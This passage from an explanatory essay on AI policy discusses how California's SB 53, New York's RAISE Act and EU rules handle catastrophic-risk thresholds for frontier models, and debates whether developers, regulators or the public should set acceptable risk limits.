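California's SB 53 lets companies set the thresholds. Companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it and describe how they define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar duty in New York.

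The duty to comply goes further than a voluntary promise. In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. But it has nothing to publish if it only starts to interpret a word such as "significant" more leniently.

California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (for New York, see Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A vague threshold makes it hard to prove that a statement is false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports,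 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York came closer to a legal limit on risk. The state's earlier bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit was still expressed in words rather than numbers. The final act follows California's text, which contains no such ban.

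European rules mention probability more directly. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, requires that measures to manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models take account of both severity and probability. The second draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, from December 2024, called for companies to state when they would stop development or deployment because they could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level. The passage that Raman and colleagues quote gives no figure for that level.

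### Does a focus on catastrophes neglect present harms?

Raman and colleagues warn that specialised thresholds for catastrophic misuse can distract from harms that AI already causes, and can let companies avoid responsibility for slower damage to society. They are especially concerned about cumulative effects, such as large-scale discrimination, from AI in critical areas.

An example supports part of the objection. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and this causes 20 deaths a year. That is twice the average of ten deaths from the model at the start of this section. But these deaths happen one at a time, so they would never reach a limit of 50 deaths in a single incident.

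The Frontier Model Forum replies that safety frameworks are an extra layer for severe and possibly irreversible harms, and that many developers have broader policies for other risks. This is a fair defence of separate rules, but it doesn't settle how much staff and attention each set should get. A common scale of expected deaths would help with the hospital example, but much less with discrimination in hiring or the spread of false information. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators and companies would first have to develop suitable measures for such harms.

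### Developers, regulators or the public?

Developers know most about their models and how people use them. Governments may know more about potential attackers, because they have intelligence they don't share with companies. Each therefore lacks information it needs to estimate the risk. Neither kind of knowledge gives developers or governments the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

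Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, because a developer earns the revenue from a model while people outside the company bear much of the danger. Raman and colleagues argue that the decision "cannot be left to industry actors alone". They point out that tolerance for risk differs between countries, and that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic elsewhere. They propose that governments set the acceptable severity of harm and that developers prove their models stay within it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds for severe risks themselves.

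The Frontier Model Forum does not say its members should make the final decision either. It writes that determining acceptable trade-offs requires "inclusive public discourse", a wide range of stakeholders and suitable governance structures. But it doesn't name a body to decide, and until one exists, each developer makes the decision itself whenever it releases a model.

Regulators may not be independent of the industry. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a nearly exact copy of California's law, which had changed significantly at the request of powerful AI developers. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the two states as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on a standard.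 A week before the governor signed the act, President Trump signed an order that aimed to override state AI laws.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was a red line, set by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt. Between 51% and 78% agreed that it would work, depending on the kind of risk. Raman and colleagues cite the survey to support their case for outside limits, but they describe the experts as agreeing that third parties need to set the thresholds, which is a broader claim than the one they were asked about. The experts did not compare this measure with a red line set by the company, so someone who thought any red line would help could also have agreed.

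Only 76 of the 303 experts whom Uuk and colleagues approached replied, and just six of those worked in industry. The researchers also asked participants to imagine that the law demanded each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them, which removes many practical objections. More of them agreed about third-party audits before release (62–87%) and reports of safety incidents (70–91%). The survey is therefore better evidence that these experts valued outside scrutiny than that they wanted outsiders to choose the limit.

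A public process would also be difficult, because people disagree about how to value lives, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues see this difficulty as a reason to start early, since companies already make these choices implicitly. They mention public consultation as one way to involve people, and cite the US nuclear regulator's safety goals as an example.

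The calculation in the invented case separates the question of how much risk is tolerable from the question of how likely an attack is, so the public would not have to estimate how many people might attempt one. A legislature could decide, after public consultation, that an added probability of 1 in 1,000 a year is tolerable. An agency with access to intelligence could estimate that two groups a year would try, and specialists could estimate that 1% of those who succeed in the laboratory would complete the attack. These numbers give the limit of 5 points, and the developer would have to show that its model stays below it. If the agency later concluded that ten groups were trying, the limit would fall to 1 point, but the legislature would not have to reconsider how much risk is tolerable.
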